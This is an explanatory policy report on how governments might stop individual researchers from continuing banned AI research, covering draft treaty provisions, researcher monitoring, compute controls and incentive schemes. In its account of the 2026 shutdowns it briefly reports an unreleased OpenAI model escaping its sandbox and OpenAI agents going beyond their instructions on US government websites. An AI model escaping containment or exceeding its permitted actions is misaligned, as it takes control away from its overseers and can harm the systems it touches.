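# Stopping individual researchers from continuing dangerous AI work after it has been shut down

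## The problem and where it stands today

A company, a regulator, a court or the parties to a treaty may one day order the shutdown of a line of artificial intelligence (AI) research that they consider too dangerous to continue. The obvious worries are that companies would disobey or rival states would cheat. But even if they all complied, one person who knows how to do the work might carry on in private, because they think the order is mistaken or see profit in ignoring it.

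A lone researcher, in this report, is someone who works alone or with a few helpers, without any institution's approval. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) sorts the likely violators of an international ban into secret government projects, established AI companies, and "rogue academics and less-resourced researchers", some of whom may act from ideology. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that favours a worldwide halt. Even so, Scher expects the academics to make progress slowly, or through some new approach to AI, "if at all". This grouping leaves out the engineer who has just left a leading company, who has that company's expertise on an academic's budget and is probably the lone researcher most worth worrying about.

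A shutdown can fail to stop one person in three quite different situations.

An employee may secretly continue the work on the employer's machines. This person has the most resources, including the company's chips, code and unreleased models, but also the most people nearby who may notice. The employer can also cut off accounts and keep records of what runs on its hardware.

A person may instead leave and continue the work privately, using savings or a backer's money, bought or rented chips, published papers, and whatever they remember. No employer would be watching, and a regulator who wanted to intervene would first have to learn that the work exists.

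The researcher may also move to another company or country where the order has no force, and may then have no need for secrecy. A competitor may be free to hire someone whose employer ordered the stop, and a laboratory abroad may be free to hire someone stopped by a national regulator. Strictly speaking, someone whose new employer approves the work is no longer a lone researcher, but the case still matters because a shutdown has not stopped the research if its experts continue it elsewhere. Only an agreement that covers the new employer would prevent this, since watching individuals more closely would not stop work that their employer approves.

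### What AI research needs

An AI model consists mostly of numbers, often many billions of them, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the model does well at some task. A language model first learns to predict text during a long stage called pretraining, and later stages teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. AI research is the search for better ways to do any of this, and it draws on people, computing power (compute), data and methods.

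Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and write the totals as powers of ten because they are so large. They often compare hardware to the H100, a chip from the American firm Nvidia that performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the arithmetic typical of training. Eight H100s at full speed would perform 10²¹ FLOP in about a day and a half.

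Scher reports a count by Barnett of the new methods that went into Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. About half of these methods had taken less than eight H100-equivalents of computing capacity to develop, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. Few households own that much computing capacity, but Scher knows of no technique that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

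*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) estimates that training frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, takes many thousands of advanced chips. This limits small experimenters in a way that the count of innovations doesn't show. People in the industry report that many ideas that work in small experiments disappoint in large ones, so someone with eight chips may have a promising method but no way to learn whether it works at scale.

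Data means text, code, images and, increasingly, problems with checkable answers. Much of it is public, though companies guard the collections they have paid to build.

Of the things needed to build an AI system, methods are the part a person can carry in their head. Better methods achieve the same capability with less compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress, so any fixed rule about chips weakens over time. Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for some dangerous capability every year, a rate invented for this example. A capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 10²¹ in ten years, because ten halvings cut the requirement about a thousandfold. On eight H100s, the job would shrink from about four years to a day and a half. Scher argues for restricting research because, if governments control only the chips, improvements in methods and data will keep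 weakening that control.

Few people can advance frontier AI. Scher's estimates range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer, and Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable. Monitoring that many people would be manageable if they kept doing the work themselves, but AI may take over some of it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A lone researcher's "few helpers" could soon be software, running in as many copies as the available chips allow.

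Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights. Users avoid the cost of the original training, and the developer cannot recall copies once the weights are published. Barnett and Scher think that, on the present course, companies will probably release highly capable models this way. Someone working at home would then start from the best free model, which is a much better position than starting from published papers.

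### The shutdowns of 2026

The companies themselves decided on the stops that made news in 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, halted development of its models twice within three months. The first halt came in July, after a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face was disclosed. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was still calling the attack OpenAI's most severe incident. Heath (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it.

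The September halt came hours after another disclosure, that OpenAI agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company promised to resume training only with additional safeguards and expected to have to pause again.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive set out principles for AI legislation and a list of voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One step was to delay pretraining the company's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while smaller-scale research continues. Amodei wanted the time to improve security and alignment, which means getting a model to act as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision. ABC News adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied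 with its progress by January.

The security work is directly relevant to lone researchers because it is partly meant to protect the model's weights. An employee who left with a copy of the weights would not have to train the model, which no private person can afford to do.

Outsiders have trouble judging how much Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining sets the company back. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, posted the key passage on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI risk. One reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that, after so public a statement, an insider would surely expose a sham. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, assumed the pause was real and modelled its effect.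 Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, found that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small largely because research and development continue during the pause.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a more lasting policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than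 people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Both announcements are voluntary and concern companies. The United States is slow to add binding rules beyond its existing statutes. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes federal legislation as largely stalled, though that could change when the Democrats take over Congress in January. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Amodei wants the government to have the power to block the training of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. If Congress granted that power, an agency could order a shutdown without the company's agreement.

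So far, though, a lone researcher has almost no restrictions to defy. Anthropic postponed one very large training run, which nobody could continue at home, and an employee who spent December inventing a better training method would be doing their job. OpenAI's limits would apply to finished models that somebody hands over for measurement, and a person working in secret would not hand one over. The problem arises once an authority bans a kind of research outright, as the draft treaty that Scher works from would do, and keeps the ban in place for a long time.

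How long a halt lasts may matter more than how strict it is. A person with a few chips will achieve very little in six weeks, but Barnett and Scher think the halt they favour could last decades, and over decades those halvings add up. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks only for a slower pace. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, and then an attempt to reach an international deal, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. A slowdown of months can tolerate some leakage, so the lone researcher is mainly a difficulty for plans like Lifland's. Anyone planning a halt meant to last a generation has to account for what a few stubborn people could do in that time.

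### Why the evidence comes from other fields

There have been almost no orders forbidding individuals to do AI research, so there is little evidence from AI on how people respond to them. Other fields have a longer record, including scientists who edited human embryos against the rules, people who ran laboratories without a licence, decades of research misconduct investigations, and whistleblowing in many industries.

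The closest parallels come from biology, but AI is mostly harder to police. A forbidden medical experiment needs a patient, and usually a clinic and staff, while work on a dangerous pathogen needs the pathogen itself. Getting any of these involves other people, who may ask questions, and the work can be discovered long afterwards through a patient or an infection. AI research needs no patient or pathogen. Scher compares it with the covert weapons programmes that intelligence agencies have hunted, and observes that chips and data centres are its only input with much of a physical footprint, and that research takes relatively few chips.

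The results of AI work also spread differently from those of medical research. A scientist who edits the genes of one embryo changes only that embryo and perhaps its descendants, and anyone who wants to repeat the work needs embryos of their own. A trained model is a file, and once it is public, punishing its author does not withdraw it. Catching someone after a first offence may therefore accomplish much less in AI than in medicine. But some biological work also spreads easily, since pathogens copy themselves and a laboratory protocol can be shared as easily as code.

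Some features of AI research help investigators. Testing an idea at full scale takes enough compute to attract attention. Researchers keep notes and logs because the work is hard to do without them. Scher also expects some rule-breakers to publish their findings, because people who think a ban is wrong often want to say so publicly.

These differences make some lessons from the older cases less useful than others. The methods inspectors use to find an illegal laboratory by its equipment or waste are little help in finding a person with a rented server. The older cases are a better guide to whether colleagues report what they know and whether a prison sentence discourages the next person, because these depend much more on people than on the technology.

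### Four views on what to do

Supporters of a ban, including Scher, want governments to restrict the research as well as the chips, and to monitor the people able to do it, because methods could still improve if only chips were controlled. Others would focus on computing power. Larsen and Dean take a similar approach in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), which proposes that independent auditors verify how AI companies use their chips and that companies shift compute away from making models more capable. Those who rely on scientists' own norms expect colleagues to notice and object before an inspector could. They can point to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. People who would leave individuals alone doubt that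 one person without an institution can get far enough to justify the surveillance, and would rather focus on large developers and defences against misuse.

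## The case for banning the research and monitoring researchers

The fullest plan for banning AI research is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It starts from the claim that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, would kill everyone if built with methods like today's. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Experts disagree about the danger, but Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a worldwide halt. The halt would last until researchers know how to build such systems safely, which could take decades. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but include it because they expect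 a halt to fail without it.

### Why limits on chips would not be enough

Algorithmic progress would steadily weaken a treaty that limited only chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year. If a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but allowed research to continue at that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s can perform that many operations in about a week. Regulators could keep lowering the compute threshold, but they would then have to find smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

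Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of progress. Such a jump might give regulators none of the warning they would get from a steady decline in the compute needed.

Scher and colleagues also worry about approaches other than deep learning, which trains large many-layered networks and underlies current frontier AI. Another approach might need so little compute that limits on chips would hardly affect it. Nobody knows whether such an approach would work, but someone without a data centre could look for one almost as well as a large company.

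### How one person could matter

Most laws work even though some people break them. The case for wanting near-perfect obedience to a ban on dangerous AI research rests on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial inventions) or grey (harmful and mixed ones). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of material that is very hard to make, but that was luck, since nobody knew it before physicists worked it out.

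Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless states get much better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

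Individuals matter in this argument because of what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. If one person in a million is like this, there are about 8,000 of them in the world. Even certain punishment would not deter them. Persuading some of them to change their minds would help little, because nobody knows in advance how many such people it would take to cause a catastrophe with a new technology. Halving the group from 8,000 to 4,000 would prevent a catastrophe only if that number is between 4,000 and 8,000. Bostrom suggests that halving the group might reduce the risk by 5% or 10%.

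The remaining option is to stop people before they act. Bostrom imagines a society in which everyone wears a camera and microphone, software watches the recordings, and officers intervene when it flags something. This would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's output. Bostrom deliberately says almost nothing about the drawbacks. He also describes much narrower measures, such as background checks on staff in some biology laboratories. Checks like these are most useful in a technology's early years, when using it still takes rare skills and special equipment. The institute's plan is closer to these checks than to monitoring everyone.

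A lone AI researcher is unlikely to belong to the apocalyptic residual. Someone who defies a shutdown probably thinks the order is mistaken and expects the work to do good, or at least to pay well. On the institute's view, the motive makes no difference to the outcome, because a well-meaning person could create something uncontrollable by accident. Many more people would disagree with a ban on AI research than would want to end civilisation, so there are more potential violators. But people with ordinary motives also have careers and families to lose, so penalties should deter most of them. Monitoring would then have to deal with the minority who were not deterred.

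No individual can yet do what Bostrom's bomb-maker does, because frontier training takes thousands of chips. Supporters of a ban fear that algorithmic progress will eventually make it possible. A lone researcher could contribute to that progress by publishing a better method, without ever training a dangerous model.

### The draft agreement

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition of as many countries as possible. The two would form its Executive Council, and a technical body would set the detailed rules. Member countries would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only methods on an approved list.

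A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. Many of these are open-weight models that nobody can withdraw, but Scher and colleagues think governments could prevent large improvements to them.

Owners would also have to keep any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Scher (2025) put the limit at eight in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given three months before the draft appeared. According to the draft, the limit may have to return to eight.

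Together, the limits make forbidden training slow on the chips that people may keep at home. The times below assume sixteen H100s running at half their top speed in a fast, low-precision format. Scher and colleagues give the one-week and two-year figures, and the ten-week figure follows from them.

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to one week |
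| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Inspectors must approve and may monitor | One to ten weeks |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve new models; ban on further training of older models | Ten weeks to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | More than two years |

Two years is a long time to keep a project secret, so the main limit would probably stop most individuals as long as methods did not improve. The limit on further training offers much less protection. Someone could download an open-weight model and exceed that limit in about ten weeks, using hardware they could own without telling anyone.

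Article VIII of the draft would ban research on methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, and on ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites. It would also ban work on designing better AI chips and improving how they are made. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. Countries could not fund, host, teach or publish forbidden work, so the ban would affect supervisors and journals as well as researchers.

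The technical body would decide which work to forbid and which to monitor. Its head could reclassify work immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. Continuing work that had begun legally could therefore become an offence, which is one reason the draft emphasizes telling people which work is forbidden.

Article IX would give that job to a national agency. The agency would stay in touch with researchers who work close to the boundary of what is banned, run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries, and impose penalties severe enough to deter violations. Each country would set its own penalties, though Scher thinks they could include prison. A footnote to the draft suggests that countries might extend the law on crimes against humanity to a researcher who deliberately tries to build superintelligence.

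The same article provides for international checks on individuals. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do the forbidden work or who now work in related areas, and could keep track of who employs them. The version that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Article IX, also provides for monitoring researchers' "whereabouts". Employment records could help identify an engineer who leaves a company to continue the work alone, because an expert with no obvious employer would stand out. For experts who might take their knowledge to a country outside the treaty, Scher's talk points to the measures the United States uses to stop intelligence and military staff from defecting.

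Article X, which covers whistleblowers and inspections, would require countries to protect people who report violations, along with their families, and offer them asylum. Confidentiality agreements could not prevent such reports. There is evidence from other fields on whether colleagues would come forward.

A country that suspected a secret project elsewhere could request a challenge inspection of a particular site. If the Executive Council agreed, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, and because the Council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could block one. With so few available, inspectors would presumably save them for suspected data centres. National police would be responsible for finding individuals with a few chips.

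### Whom to watch, and how

The number of people to watch depends on what kind of work seems dangerous. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in the papers and announcements for six leading models, including GPT-5 and Kimi K2. They raised this to about 5,000 to allow for companies that don't publish such lists. The group that matters most may be much smaller. David Luan, who headed an AI laboratory at Amazon, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with an enormous compute budget.

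Wider definitions give much larger numbers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, the most relevant chip and hardware companies employ around a million, and millions or tens of millions know at least the basics of AI. A former company engineer would be on the shortest of these lists, but someone working on an unconventional approach might be only on the longest, and no government could interview that many people.

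Scher's later catalogue of 28 mechanisms for verifying a ban falls into four groups. Eight are for finding covert projects, twelve for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, and five for checking what known chips are being used for. The other three are meant to prevent the development or spread of AI systems, methods and data that would help someone carry on. Most of the mechanisms are designed for organisations that cooperate. Those that would help against an individual are mainly in the first group. Scher ranks the mechanisms in that group by a rough judgement of costs and benefits, with whistleblowers first and intelligence gathering second.

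Intelligence agencies could watch people they already consider high-risk by intercepting their communications, talking to those around them, and checking financial records for chip rentals or hiring. Finding someone they have never heard of is much harder. Scher suggests that agencies also read what researchers publish, as nuclear inspectors already read the open scientific literature, but this would miss anyone who doesn't publish.

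Interviews would be a cheaper and more open way to check on known experts. Inspectors would ask the experts whether they had done any restricted research since the ban began, and an official from the researcher's own country might sit in to prevent misconduct. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. They can check the staff's answers against the plant's equipment and records, but inspectors may have no such evidence if a researcher has worked alone at home.

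This is presumably why Scher puts polygraphs, or lie detectors, near the bottom of the group. The CIA and the National Security Agency require all their staff to take polygraphs, but Scher acknowledges, citing a 2003 review by the US National Research Council, that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Scher still thinks a weak signal could be a useful reason to investigate further.

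That would be a sensible use for a handful of suspects, but much less so for a whole profession. Suppose 20 out of 20,000 researchers are breaking the ban, and a polygraph test catches 16 of them while wrongly flagging one honest person in ten. These numbers are invented and may well overstate the polygraph's accuracy. Investigators would have to look into about 2,000 people, of whom 16 had broken the ban.

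A search warrant would give investigators better evidence, because research leaves behind notes, code and experimental results. Scher proposes that an international judge approve each search, to stop governments from ignoring violations by their own people or harassing a rival's. The closest precedent is again the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any other, though none ever has. Investigators would also need a reason to suspect someone before asking for a warrant, so warrants depend on the other methods to provide that reason.

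Police could also run sting operations. Officers could pose as recruiters for a secret project and see who accepts, or ask chip owners to rent out hardware for illegal work. Police already use similar methods against drug dealers and terrorists. A sting would catch only people who need something from a stranger, so it would miss a researcher who already has enough chips and wants no helpers. It might still deter everyone else, since any offer of help could come from the police.

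Under pre-registration, high-risk researchers would submit their plans before starting, and reviewers would reject any that involved prohibited work. Scher expects the main benefit to be fewer accidental violations. Someone working in secret would not submit a plan, but the rule would make deliberate violations easier to prosecute. The prosecutor may only have to show that the researcher did the work without registering it, instead of having to show that a new training method was dangerous enough to be illegal, which experts might dispute for months. The weakness is in the review, because nobody can reliably predict where a line of research will lead.

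An employee who secretly continues the research at work is easier to deal with. Scher suggests having AI systems screen all code at high-risk companies, installing monitoring software on staff computers and, in the strictest version, making researchers work in secure rooms without personal devices.

Researchers outside such a company may be easiest to detect when they try to test an idea at scale. If inspectors reviewed the training code on all large clusters, they could spot a method that no one had published or approved and ask where it came from. Scher considers this one of the most valuable mechanisms. Researchers could still work at home, but they would find it hard to use their results on any large cluster that the authorities knew about.

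### How much a leaky ban could achieve

Scher guesses that a ban would reduce the total effort going into frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most people and companies obey the law, investors would withdraw, and the work would carry a stigma. Scher calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the rules.

If the guess is roughly right, a ban could delay progress for a long time without stopping everyone. On the very crude assumption that progress is proportional to effort, a threefold saving in compute would take ten years instead of one with a tenth of the effort, and the fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP would take about 42 years instead of four. With a hundredth of the effort, that fall would take more than four centuries. This seems a stronger argument for the ban than any of the detection methods, because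 the ban would only need to discourage most of the field, not catch every lone researcher.

The estimate could be badly wrong in the other direction, though. The people who carried on would be the most determined, and some might be among the most able. One invention as important as the transformer would eliminate about 18 of those 42 years. And if AI systems can do the research, the amount of research will depend less on how many people are willing to break the law and more on how many unmonitored chips they have. Scher expects AI to be doing a large share, perhaps all, of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect.

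### Paying researchers to do something else

A ban would put many AI researchers out of work, and an unemployed expert has more reason to continue the research privately. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest incentives alongside the penalties. Their precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994 to give Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

*Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Christoff, 2001), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, estimates that 30,000 to 75,000 people had developed such weapons for the Soviet Union. Many were badly paid after the country collapsed, and Western governments feared that they would sell their knowledge abroad. The United States and other donors funded a centre that paid for civilian research projects, often with foreign scientists. By 2011 the donors had spent about $1 billion and reached tens of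 thousands of experts, according to The Moscow Times (2011).

Early reviews were favourable. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) found that grants had reached over 12,000 scientists and engineers in five countries, and judged the programme successful and modest in cost. Alessi and Lehman's *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (1998) credited it with keeping thousands of weapons scientists at home. But the number of grant recipients doesn't measure how many would otherwise have gone to work for a hostile state, and some surely would have stayed anyway.

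Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber investigated this by surveying more than 600 Russian scientists at twenty institutes. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* notes that the ministry of atomic energy refused them access to its institutes, so the survey left out some of the scientists with the most worrying knowledge.

Others thought the money had partly backfired. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, said that the centre had supported institutes that still worked on weapons, which had probably undone whatever good it did (Lincoln Daily News, 2011). Auditors had raised a similar concern about a related programme at the US Department of Energy. Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008) recounts a charge that the programme had "perversely funded a younger generation" of weapons scientists. The department claimed to have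 created more than 2,700 long-term jobs, but it had not independently checked the number.

By then the original problem had shrunk. A senior Russian official told the GAO that his country's economy was strong and its scientists no longer posed a risk. Russia gave notice in July 2011 that it would leave the Moscow centre. *The life and legacy of Moscow's science center* (Schweitzer, 2012) reports that Russian officials regarded the centre's mission as accomplished.

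So the centre was probably worth its modest cost, although nobody knows how many scientists it kept from selling their skills. AI researchers would cost more. A billion dollars shared among tens of thousands of people comes to at most about $50,000 each over 17 years, which would tempt few engineers at a leading AI company. Governments could still afford to pay more, because the group is small. Paying 5,000 people $500,000 a year, for example, would cost $2.5 billion a year.

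A bigger difference is motive. The weapons scientists needed an income, which a grant provided. Money might satisfy an AI researcher who had hoped to get rich, but it would do little for one who believes the ban is wrong. Sokolski's objection would also apply, since the work that suits these people best is close to the work they would have to give up and would keep their skills fresh.

### What the plan's authors concede

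In the 2025 talk, Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points and described the list of verification methods as "a kitchen sink approach". Scher and colleagues are only a little more confident in the written draft. They think that intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret effort, but that a small one might involve only a few people and ordinary hardware. They expect finding chips to become quite difficult below about 100 H100-equivalents, but their own limit is 16. Scher remains uncertain how easily countries could verify the restrictions.

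The authors also acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers. Scher warns that officials could use some of the mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher considers whistleblower channels among the least dangerous. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom, argues that repression may also produce people who want civilisation destroyed, though its main example comes from a novel.

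Scher and colleagues suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. They also argue that the present course is worse for freedom than a ban, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. That argument will persuade only people who think superintelligence is a real prospect. Others will see the ban as a large increase in state power to prevent something that may never happen.

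The plan's supporters do not think that it could work indefinitely. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* argues that researchers would probably find much more efficient methods in time, or "some rogue actor would eventually succeed at subverting a ban". The authors would use the time before then to raise human intelligence through biotechnology, in the hope that much smarter people could build superintelligence safely. They suspect that keeping humanity where it is forever would require draconian control of what people think and do, and say they would oppose it even without such control.

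## The case for controlling computing power instead of people

Even under the plan to monitor researchers, national police would still have to look for individuals with a few chips. Specialists in compute governance, which means steering AI through the hardware it runs on, would rather track the chips. They think a government can do this without asking people what they are working on. They accept that small clusters would escape tracking, partly because watching every small computer would be intolerable and partly because they doubt that a small cluster can achieve much.

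### Why chips are easier to watch

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest statement of this view. Its nineteen authors include people from OpenAI, several universities and policy institutes. They point out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, which makes them hard for a government to restrict. Chips are physical objects, and a large training run needs thousands of them, usually in one data centre that uses a lot of power. A seller can refuse to supply chips, and anyone who knows how many a company has can calculate the most computing it could have done with them. Very few firms can make the best chips. Nvidia designs most of those on the open market, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns.

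Cost also limits the number of large buyers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A regulator could identify every customer of that size.

Controlling computing power should therefore intrude less on privacy than controlling people. A regulator can learn that a firm has ten thousand chips from its invoices and perhaps a visit to its data centre. The firm's engineers don't have to answer questions about their friends, travel or opinions of the shutdown, as they might in an interview with inspectors. Sastry and colleagues still warn that overly broad rules could threaten personal privacy. They would exempt small-scale computing and use controls on compute only for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance.

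*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. It studies how states could check each other's use of thousands of chips over several months "without intruding on smaller-scale activities", so its scheme deliberately excludes a lone researcher.

Controlling computing power would still involve watching some people. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough if fully developed. Three use hardware: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. The hardware layers still need a lot of research before anyone can trust them against a determined cheat, so the layers that states could use soonest all depend on people. But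 those people would mostly be staff at large data centres, a much smaller group than everyone who knows how to train a model.

Smaller clusters also lack most of what makes chips easy to monitor. Two eight-H100 servers together draw about 20 kilowatts, far too little to stand out among a city's electricity bills. Sastry and colleagues concede that some specialised models could be dangerous despite needing little compute, and that policymakers would need other tools for those.

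### What the controls would show about one person

Suppose an engineer leaves a leading company after a shutdown and wants to continue the work privately on sixteen H100s, the most the draft agreement would let anyone keep undeclared.

If the engineer buys chips to continue the work, the sale is the first chance to detect it. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry of AI chips, in which sellers would report who bought each chip and owners would report any resale. An official who saw two servers go to a private address could then ask what they were for. The registry is still a proposal, and American export controls produce records mainly when chips leave the country, so a sale between two Americans leaves an ordinary invoice that no regulator routinely sees. The registry would also cover only high-end data-centre chips, not the graphics cards in home computers.

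The next step would be to check where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a simple way to do this and a sophisticated one. In the simple one, inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. In the sophisticated one, a chip exchanges messages with servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds shows the chip is at most 300 kilometres from the server. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

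A check like this could reveal that chips had disappeared from a declared data centre. It would reveal much less about chips the engineer had bought openly, because knowing which region they are in does not show how they are being used. Inspections could begin at once wherever governments agreed to them. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought most of the other methods they reviewed would need years of development, and a year later Baker and colleagues still listed unsolved security problems.

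The engineer might rent chips instead. A cloud provider knows which account is paying, how many chips it is using and for how long. It can use the bill to calculate an upper limit on the size of any training run, without looking at the customer's code or data. For example, someone who rents 64 H100s for thirty days can perform at most about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. A customer check would also record the person's identity and stated purpose, and could link several small accounts to one person.

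To learn what the chips are doing, the provider would need to infer the type of work from signs such as power use or the traffic between chips, which is called workload classification. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult against a state that is trying to deceive inspectors, though easier if inspectors can look at the code for a while. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust its parameters, while a model that answers users mostly sends out text. A group of 128 chips with fast internal connections and only a slow external one could therefore serve users but could hardly join a large training run.

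That would not affect the engineer, whose experiments fit easily inside one such group. At this size, classification might show that the engineer is training a language model, but a student training a small model for a course could produce the same pattern. Telling them apart requires reading the code, because the difference is in the method.

The last control is on the AI models that the engineer uses as assistants. A company that sells access to a model receives the engineer's requests, so it can see much more of the research than a cloud provider can. It could refuse to help with forbidden experiments, limit how many copies of the model one customer runs, or close the account. The leading companies already scan requests for signs of cyberattacks and other misuse, and in 2025 OpenAI began asking some business customers for an identity document before they could use its most advanced models.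 But these companies have little reason to scan for dangerous AI research while no law forbids it.

If such a law passed, this might become the most useful control, because a lone researcher without strong AI assistants would work much more slowly. It also most resembles watching people, since it involves reading what they write. An engineer could avoid it by running an open-weight model on the sixteen chips, but that assistant would be weaker and would take up some of the chips.

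### What became of customer checks

In 2024, the United States came close to requiring cloud providers to check their customers, though only foreign ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that also administers export controls, proposed the requirement in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Its main worry was foreign hackers who rented American servers to disguise where they were.

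The proposal would have required providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. *Cloud Services Compliance*, by Bombach, Brennan and colleagues, lists the details providers would have collected, including names, addresses, sources of payment and the internet addresses customers connected from. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, providers would also have had to report any foreign customer whose business with them could result in a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. This duty would have applied even to providers that deliberately avoided finding out.

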